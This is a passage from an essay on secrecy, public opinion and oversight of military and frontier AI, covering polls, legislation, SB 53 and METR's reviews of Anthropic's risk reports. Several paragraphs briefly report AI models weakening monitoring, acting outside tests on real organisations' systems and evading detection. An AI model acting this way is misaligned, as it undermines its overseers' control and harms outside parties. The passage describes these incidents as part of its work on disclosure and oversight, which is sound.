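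A tenured professor also risked fairly little by refusing the NSA. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic in March for refusing a different demand. There is no evidence that this influenced the company's answer, and the company had other good reasons to be careful with the findings. But after March, any AI company would have found it hard to treat a request from that department as purely voluntary.

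The NSA is now considering formal restrictions, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The proposals would require people in the AI industry to have a security clearance for sensitive code-breaking work, let the agency see important findings first, and limit how much ordinary customers can use commercial models to search for weaknesses. Officials had shown the plan to the companies before Reuters published it. Industry groups and independent experts then argued that such controls would damage national security, according to Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026).

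This time a leak let people object while the rules were still proposals. The clearance requirement is especially important because the government can refuse or revoke a clearance, as it revoked Oppenheimer's. A researcher who needed a clearance to do this work would no longer be an independent expert on whether the NSA was right to restrict that work.

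## Surveys and experiments on what the public knows and how it judges

The harm that secrecy about AI does to democracy depends on whether most people care how governments use it and could judge that use sensibly if they had the facts. Polls from 2025 and 2026 are a reasonable guide to what people want. It is harder to find out whether facts would change their minds, and many of the best experiments on this question concern nuclear weapons and covert operations.

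Researchers have tested the public's knowledge of AI less often than its opinions. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults to identify the AI in six everyday examples, such as product recommendations, and 30% got all six right. People have probably learned more since then, but judging a targeting system takes much more knowledge than recognising AI in a product recommendation.

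### Opinions about military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, assume that most people can't assess a military system in technical detail and so rely on attitudes they already have. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

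People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the automatic defence system lowest, but its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. These distinctions are sensible and close to those that specialists in military ethics draw.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a person's opinion of AI in general. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. Someone who likes their chatbot may therefore think well of software that picks targets, even though how well a chatbot writes is no evidence of a targeting tool's error rate. None of the six questions mentioned an error rate, so we can't tell from the survey whether people would have taken one into account.

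People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may regard AI as powerful and expect other countries to have it, but the survey can't confirm this.

Americans also seem willing to give up autonomous weapons if others do. In the summer of 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults and found that majorities in both parties favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Supporting such a treaty is consistent with wanting automatic defence systems while rivals have them. Fermi and Rabi took much the same position on the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

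### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

On February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, paid for the poll. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% thought companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even when the government disagrees.

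Three more polls followed in early March. Two came from the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and Demand Progress (2026). The third was Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict how their technology is used, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
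| ARI, March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | Should the military have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons? | 66% yes, 18% no, 16% unsure |
| Demand Progress, March 6–8 | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | Nearly half for Anthropic |

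All four lean towards Anthropic, partly because of their wording. Few people object to "safeguards", and ARI's question covers surveillance and weapons together, so respondents who worried about only one of them could not say so. The wording of a later poll, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), favoured Anthropic more strongly. Before asking what people thought about AI in war, it told them that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had then blacklisted it. It gave no reason for the Pentagon's position, so it is not surprising that many respondents praised Anthropic.

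Comparing answers within a single poll is more informative. Demand Progress found that 66% of voters opposed compelled access for analysing Americans' personal data, 13 points more than opposed it for military operations. The company had refused both uses, so support for the company alone doesn't explain the difference.

In the ITIF poll, 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said companies have a responsibility to set limits. The two groups differed more when asked about the dispute by name. Among people who had heard of it, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called punishing Anthropic an overreach. Many people may have judged the dispute by who was involved, much as Wildavsky argued senators did with missile defence.

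The questions in the table gave respondents no information about how reliable the model was or how often it refused lawful orders, which were the facts the two sides disputed.

In late 2025 Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Leodex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies*. More people trusted the government, and 43% trusted independent experts. Over 70% of respondents, and 68% of Republicans, wanted the government to help regulate AI, though this doesn't show that they trusted it to regulate well. The finding that few people trust AI companies is fairly credible, because Anthropic is an AI company and had no obvious reason to exaggerate that distrust.

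Americans therefore put more trust in experts who mostly can't see unreleased models than in the companies that build them. Giving those experts access might make public debate better informed, but it wouldn't persuade everyone. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

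### The gap between insiders and the public

Anthropic also asked its own staff what they expected from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do.

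The surveys took place in August 2026, with 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees. A Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes a difference in method that affects the comparison. The public could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question. If 15% gave that answer to the Nobel question, the 39% who expected such a discovery would be only about 33% of all adults. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

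Knowledge of unreleased models may not be the main reason staff and the public answered differently. If it were, we might expect staff to rate AI's present abilities much higher too, and they didn't. Staff may still know something the public doesn't, since they can see how fast unreleased models are improving.

The gap has other plausible causes. Anthropic's staff use AI heavily, and 59% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and once there, they have a financial interest in being right. Sacher and colleagues emphasise experience with AI. They found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason about the economy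 in the same way but expect different things from AI.

Experts outside the leading companies are also more hopeful than the public. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the US public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and many were academics with no access to a company's unreleased models. Much of the difference between experts and the public must therefore come from something other than company secrets.

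Comparing Anthropic's staff with outside researchers who use Claude just as heavily would better test the role of secrecy. If the staff still expected much more, inside knowledge would be a likelier explanation, although the kind of person who joins the company could account for some of the difference. Nobody can yet say which group is right about 2030. For now, the survey is better evidence that ministers who take advice only from AI companies will hear an unusual view of the future.

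### Is lay opinion incoherent?

The journalist Walter Lippmann and the political scientist Gabriel Almond doubted that the public had stable, organised views on foreign policy. From 1993, Kerry Herron and Hank Jenkins-Smith tested this in a long series of surveys about nuclear weapons, a subject on which much information is secret. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, sponsored the surveys. The researchers asked many of the same questions of the general public and of elite groups that included scientists and state legislators.

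Herron and Jenkins-Smith found that lay opinion was more orderly than Lippmann and Almond had feared. People who saw greater benefits in nuclear weapons were more willing to keep them and pay for them, and average views changed gradually, in ways that made sense given events. Elites held more internally consistent views that followed ideology more closely, but those views were not necessarily more accurate.

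These surveys weaken the argument that ordinary people can't think about such subjects at all, but they don't show that people had the right facts. Both senators and members of the public can overestimate the reliability of a missile defence and still hold consistent views about whether to build it.

### What a secret label does

A government that can't publish its evidence often asks people to trust that the evidence is good, and people may be too ready to agree. In three experiments, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014, *The Secrecy Heuristic*) found that people treated secrecy as a sign of quality.

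A press article reposted as *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) describes two experiments. In one, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support certain foreign politicians. They learned one good thing and one bad thing about each politician. The average recommendation was 2.53 out of 5 when the bad fact was labeled secret and 3.01 when the good fact was.

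In the other, 56 students read two real government papers about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The State Department's paper supported American intervention to stop the sale, and the National Security Council's opposed it (Roggeveen 2013, *Want your report to be read and believed?*). Students who thought the Council's paper had been classified rated its quality at 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public rated the same text at 6.89. The effect across both papers was smaller, at 7.46 against 6.93 (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). In the third experiment, people also judged others' decisions more favorably when those decisions relied on secret information.

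A commenter on Richey's article, who signed as Dick Heuer, the name of a well-known writer on intelligence analysis, objected that nobody had shown this trust to be mistaken. Classified reports may indeed be more accurate than newspapers, so someone who can't check a document might reasonably treat the classified label as a sign of accuracy. The label is a less useful sign when the people applying it also want to win the argument, as American officials did before the invasion of Iraq.

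These were small studies with modest effects, and other work suggests that visible secrecy can have the opposite result. Dartmouth (2016) describes experiments by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and nine undergraduates on whether government documents can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. People who read the documents in full were less likely to believe the theory than people who read nothing about it. Blacked-out passages weakened that effect. The findings are compatible because Travers and colleagues let people read the whole secret, while those who read Nyhan's redacted documents could see that part was still hidden.

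Officials can also reveal a little information without taking responsibility for it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments in which comments from unnamed officials could raise support for using force, because people took them as a sign that the operation would succeed. An anonymous briefing that a targeting system works well might have the same effect, and the public would have no test results to check it against.

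### Informed people may choose force

Information about a weapon can make people more willing to support its use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% among respondents told that the weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% among those told that the weapons were offensive and worked no better. Support also rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons. Suppliers and defence ministries hold most of the evidence about whether the weapons work, so they have considerable influence over which description the public hears.

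In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria that the United States could attack with either nuclear or conventional weapons. When the two attacks were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. About half preferred it when it had a 90% chance of success and the conventional attack had a 45% chance.

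In a survey experiment published in 2017, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States had to choose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the nuclear strike. When the strike would kill two million civilians, about 48% still preferred it.

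Respondents knew the death tolls, so ignorance of the numbers can't explain these answers, but numbers are only one kind of information. In 2021 Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found that people were less supportive of using nuclear weapons after reading vivid details of what the weapons do to victims. A briefing on a targeting system could report 495 wrongly flagged vehicles, or it could describe what happened to a family in one of them. The description might change more votes, even though it adds no statistics.

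Openness also does not guarantee that people will want more of it. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) ran three experiments on covert action, each with 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about an invented crisis abroad, such as a rebellion against a brutal dictator, in which the US government helped the rebels. In some versions the government told the American public about the operation, and in others it kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, then gave a second rating after learning whether the operation had worked.

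| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the result | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret military force or aid | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some told that most of the public opposed the operation | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy gave no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

People disliked secrecy, but the operation's success mattered about 2.5 to 6.5 times as much. They disliked secrecy most when it did nothing to help the operation. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found a similar pattern in diplomacy. Respondents accepted secrecy more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less readily when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. These judgments seem broadly consistent with American classification rules, which forbid officials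 to use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

Myrick truthfully told respondents what the government had done and whether it had worked. Real voters often lack this information, and a government that hides an operation can usually hide its failure too. It makes sense for people to forgive secrecy after a success only if they would also have heard about the failures.

Together, the experiments give good reason to doubt that informed citizens will restrain their governments. People might learn exactly how a targeting system works and vote to buy more of them. That doesn't strengthen the case for guardianship, because public deliberation is supposed to let citizens choose, whatever they choose. The experiments also suggest that those choices depend heavily on how well a weapon works and what it does to people, and governments often withhold these facts.

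### Briefing citizens before asking them

Most of these respondents had a few minutes to consider a paragraph of invented facts. A deliberative poll gives people more time. Organisers survey a representative sample, give them a briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum on AI chatbots for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 members of the public from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be. They became somewhat more positive about AI, but they also wanted companies to tell users when they are dealing with a machine.

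It is less clear why their opinions changed. Stanford ran the event and outside advisers reviewed the briefing material, but Meta, which makes chatbots, commissioned the event and chose its subject. There is no sign that anyone rigged the discussion, but a poll organised by a trade union, with a briefing about lost jobs, might have moved opinion the other way.

Choosing the experts for a deliberative poll would be much harder if the subject were a secret military system. The organiser of a poll on missile defence in 1968 could have invited Bethe to argue with a Pentagon official, and both would have known the subject well. But an outside critic of the system that picks out vehicles in drone video would have to guess its error rate, as Wiesner and his allies guessed at the ABM's performance.

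Researchers have not yet run the most direct test of how secrecy affects AI debates. It would give some citizens real secrets about an AI system and others only the public account. A ministry could do this safely with a retired system. It would randomly divide a few hundred citizens into two groups and give both the original press release. One group would also get the full test results and a statistician from outside the ministry to explain them. Both groups would then vote on whether the ministry should have bought the system.

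If the groups voted the same way, secrecy probably made little difference to that decision, at least for people with a day to think about it. A large gap between the groups would be the best evidence so far that secrecy affected the decision. AI companies could run the same test with their records of how often a model had refused lawful military requests, and compare the results with the March 2026 polls.

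## Oversight on the record: legislatures, outside testers and employees

Governments show secrets to a few legislators, inspectors or testers, and rarely to randomly chosen citizens. Everyone else has to rely on what those few do with the knowledge. Some AI companies now give outside reviewers similar access. These arrangements differ in who sees the secrets, what those people may say about them, and whether they can stop anything.

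### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of Congress, to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and it later gained a say in the commission's spending. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote that it was probably the most powerful committee Congress had ever had.

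The committee's access was sometimes very valuable. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. Their secret report to President Kennedy helped persuade the government to fit locks to the weapons. Publishing the report then might have helped a saboteur, so secret oversight made sense here, although voters learned the details only decades later. The committee could also inform the public when it wanted to. In 1957 it held open hearings on fallout, at which scientists disagreed about the danger.

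On most questions, though, the committee wanted more nuclear technology, sooner. As its chairman, Brien McMahon pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee backed nuclear submarines, which worked, and a nuclear-powered bomber, which had cost about $1 billion when Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after two members, limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Several leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico and Washington.

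William Borden, the committee's executive director until 1953, also helped to punish a dissenter, Oppenheimer. Borden firmly supported the hydrogen bomb and had studied Oppenheimer's security file. In November 1953, after leaving the committee, he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter led to the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's career as an adviser.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The joint committee had much the same conflict, and Congress abolished it in 1977. The committee had more access and power than any AI overseer has today. Its main weakness was that its members mostly shared the programme's aims, while other legislators who disagreed lacked the information to argue.

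### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give itself its own experts. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised the office. Staff with clearances could study secret programmes. The office normally published its findings, but it had no power to block anything.

Its work on President Reagan's missile defence plan shows what such an office can do. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for it after seeing classified research, and concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts check it and stood by it. A longer study in 1988 warned that the system's software might well fail catastrophically the first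 time anyone used it in a war. The Pentagon would not declassify much of the material on how an enemy might defeat the system, so the public version left that material out but kept the main conclusion.

In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its studies took too long, often more than a year, and some thought it favoured Democrats. Slowness would be a more serious problem for AI, since a study of one frontier model could be out of date before it appeared. But a study of how often analysts wrongly accept a computer's suggestions would stay useful for longer. GAO has since taken over some of the office's work.

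### The bills of 2026

By the summer of 2026, legislators had some facts about AI in targeting from journalists and a lawsuit. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) collects several of them. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. In June, a Pentagon official swore in a court filing that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped the military strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war.

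Senators introduced six bills that deal with the risks of military AI:

| Sponsors | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Testing and certification, with exemptions if Congress is told and doesn't object |
| Schiff | A named commander answerable for each attack or type of attack; tests with civilians realistically present |
| Slotkin | Bans on AI launching nuclear weapons, on some domestic surveillance and on killing without human judgement |
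| Gillibrand | Records and audits of the most consequential uses; notice to Congress, sometimes delayed |
| Kelly | Weapons designed so that people can understand and control them; records of targeting decisions |
| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills of military personnel |

Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on killing without human judgement if, among other conditions, the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. Legislators would need much the same comparison for the system that picks out vehicles in drone video. An average error rate could still mislead, because a system that matched its analysts over a year might do much worse than them in snow.

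In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the annual defence bill, and its Republican majority accepted the text. The draft would require the military to keep records of how a system selected targets and to collect reports of failures and near misses, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It also included Slotkin's three bans, without the waiver. But it relied on the Pentagon office that had lost most of its authorised posts in 2025 to do the testing, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

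The House version left more to the Pentagon, though the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had agreed on, but it was not yet law. Negotiators can drop provisions from either version.

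The Senate bills protect civilians less than their sponsors' speeches might suggest. Just Security found that none of them systematically requires a study of likely civilian harm before the military uses an AI system, or a review of the AI's part in a strike that killed civilians. The bills also focus on the final decision to fire, although software may have suggested the target much earlier and the person who approves the strike may never look at the data behind that suggestion.

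The previous year's defence law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of waiving its rules on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. Lawfare notes that the law also requires each intelligence agency to track how well and how safely its AI works.

The same law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but only by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. The Pentagon could therefore leave out the system for drone video if 200 analysts used it. The law also required the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 1, 2026, to plan for advanced AI. At the end of June, no public document showed whether it had done so, and the law didn't require the Pentagon to tell anyone.

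### O'Keefe's proposal

Most of these bills set rules in advance. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) argues that Congress can't foresee every choice officials will make when they build and use an AI system. It proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous systems one at a time.

Congress would first list the government functions that are easiest to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence, and ban the use of AI in them. A president who wanted to use an AI system for one of these functions would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the test results, the safeguards, who could use the system and for what. Congress could change the proposal before voting on it as an ordinary bill. The approval would cover only that system and could expire after a set time. Agencies could test systems without permission, and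 Congress might exempt narrow AI tools. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would risk criminal penalties.

O'Keefe bases this on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and they worry about prosecution and their reputations, whereas an AI system may do whatever its operators ask. If one system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of who runs the department.

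O'Keefe's plan would also require an agency to wait for Congress's approval before deploying a system, whereas at present it can usually deploy one unless Congress stops it. The debate would then come before officials had spent years building their work around the system.

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too divided and knows too little to do this well. He would give it a new research office with both partisan and shared staff, including people with security clearances who could examine classified systems. The office would belong to Congress because the main government testers work for the president. It would help with expertise, but it wouldn't stop a majority from approving whatever its own president wanted, or from blocking a useful system because the other party had proposed it.

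O'Keefe wants Congress to fund prototypes generously so that suppliers will take part despite the risk of rejection. But the history of the joint committee suggests that legislators may find it hard to vote against a system after paying for it for several years, perhaps in their own states. His suggested list also concentrates on government power at home, so it would not cover a targeting system for use abroad unless Congress added one. And since suppliers replace their models so often, Congress would have to decide whether a system with a new model is still the one it approved. O'Keefe would let Congress specify permitted changes in advance, but if it permitted too much, its vote would do little to limit the system.

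### Disclosure laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained very large models.

| What the developer must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| A safety framework, including how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use | The public |
| A report when it releases a new frontier model | The public |
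| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report on a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This requirement is close to second-order publicity. The state keeps incident reports confidential, so the public will learn much less about them. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out names.

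The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An event like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident. The episode in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring might qualify, since the law covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would make that judgement first. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

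SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't require a developer to assess what could go wrong when the Pentagon uses its model lawfully. The requirements it does impose may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 defence bill could include another attempt to override such laws, after Congress dropped one from the previous year's bill.

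The EU AI Act requires more of developers and has a wider military exclusion. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of what companies send to the AI Office stays confidential.

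The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exclusion reflects who has the authority to make rules more than how risky the systems are. The Act would not cover the vehicle-spotting system if only a defence ministry used it, but would if the police later used it to watch traffic. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's other rules, but not narrowing the military exclusion. European voters who want a check on military AI therefore have to rely on their own parliaments.

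### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It can publish findings but can't block a model. In July 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, so the episode embarrassed the testers as well as the company. The institute still published a report on August 4, followed in October by a fuller investigation released alongside Anthropic's own.

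Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on agreements with companies. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the American office and the British one jointly published results of pre-release tests on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Governments can evidently publish such results without revealing how to build a model.

Since then, the American government has done more of its work with the companies out of public view. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the White House's "ad-hoc" strategy. The American office belongs to the executive branch, which also buys and uses the models. Its staff may be excellent, but legislators who ask whether the Pentagon chose the right system should want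 a second opinion from outside that branch.

### METR's reviews

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its models, including unreleased ones. The public version had passages removed but still contained much that reflected poorly on the company. The sections that Zvi (2026) lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include one on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

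METR, which had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from models pursuing unintended goals was unlikely. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

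Examples in the internal version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version would have been too optimistic about it.

This can happen even if a company is completely honest. It has good security reasons to withhold descriptions of incidents its monitoring missed, while those it caught are safer to publish. Suppose the monitoring caught 18 of the 20 incidents in a public report, but only two of another five that were kept secret. The public would calculate a miss rate of 10%, when the real rate is five out of 25, or 20%.

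Readers of a redacted safety report should therefore expect the missing parts to be worse than the rest, on average, but they can't work out how much worse. An outside reviewer can help by saying whether the hidden evidence is favourable or unfavourable without describing it, as METR did. Edward Stern did much the same after his classified briefing on missile defence.

How much we can trust such a reviewer depends on the terms of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This critical review was published, but under terms like those, the public might never hear about one that a company had stopped.

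Other METR reviews had different terms:

- In March 2026 METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.
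- For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared much more private data. It could remove non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it.

In the November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader could use that disagreement to question the company without seeing the private data.

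Sharing records with outside testers can also help a company find incidents it has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The public learned of the January incident in September.

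SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors.

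METR's criticisms that autumn are some evidence that its friendships haven't made it timid. Still, although it can tell the public that a safety case is weak, it has no authority to make the company fix it or delay a model. It also needs the company's consent for access, so it depends on the company even if its staff are paid by others.

### Employees

Employees who build a system see more of it than outside reviewers do, and some have tried to stop its use. In 2018 Google staff learned that their company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone video. Thousands signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

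The Google letter was much more successful than Szilard's petition, which never reached Truman. The protest gave the public a reason to discuss the technology and changed who supplied it, but the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. Maven was used in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to Just Security, and it later became the Pentagon's main AI software platform.

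Google dropped its promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The company argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Staff had less influence by then. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A company can change its own principles without the vote needed to change a law.

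Employees can object only to work they know about. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may affect combat. They also found that researchers had been largely absent from discussions of how to govern military AI, although armed forces around the world say they lack the expertise to keep their rules up to date. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers to help write the rules, which would use their knowledge before a dispute starts.

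Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those employees, refused to sign. After the press reported the practice, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for a "right to warn" the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal.

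SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally. The law does not give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper, or to the many engineers who don't work on those risks.

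Whistleblower laws do more to inform overseers than voters. Suppose an engineer at the supplier of the vehicle-spotting system knew that it performed badly in snow. If the military's use was lawful, SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer, even one who worked on safety. If the error rate was classified, telling a journalist could be a crime. An engineer with a clearance might be able to tell an inspector general or the right committee of Congress, but they couldn't tell the public either.

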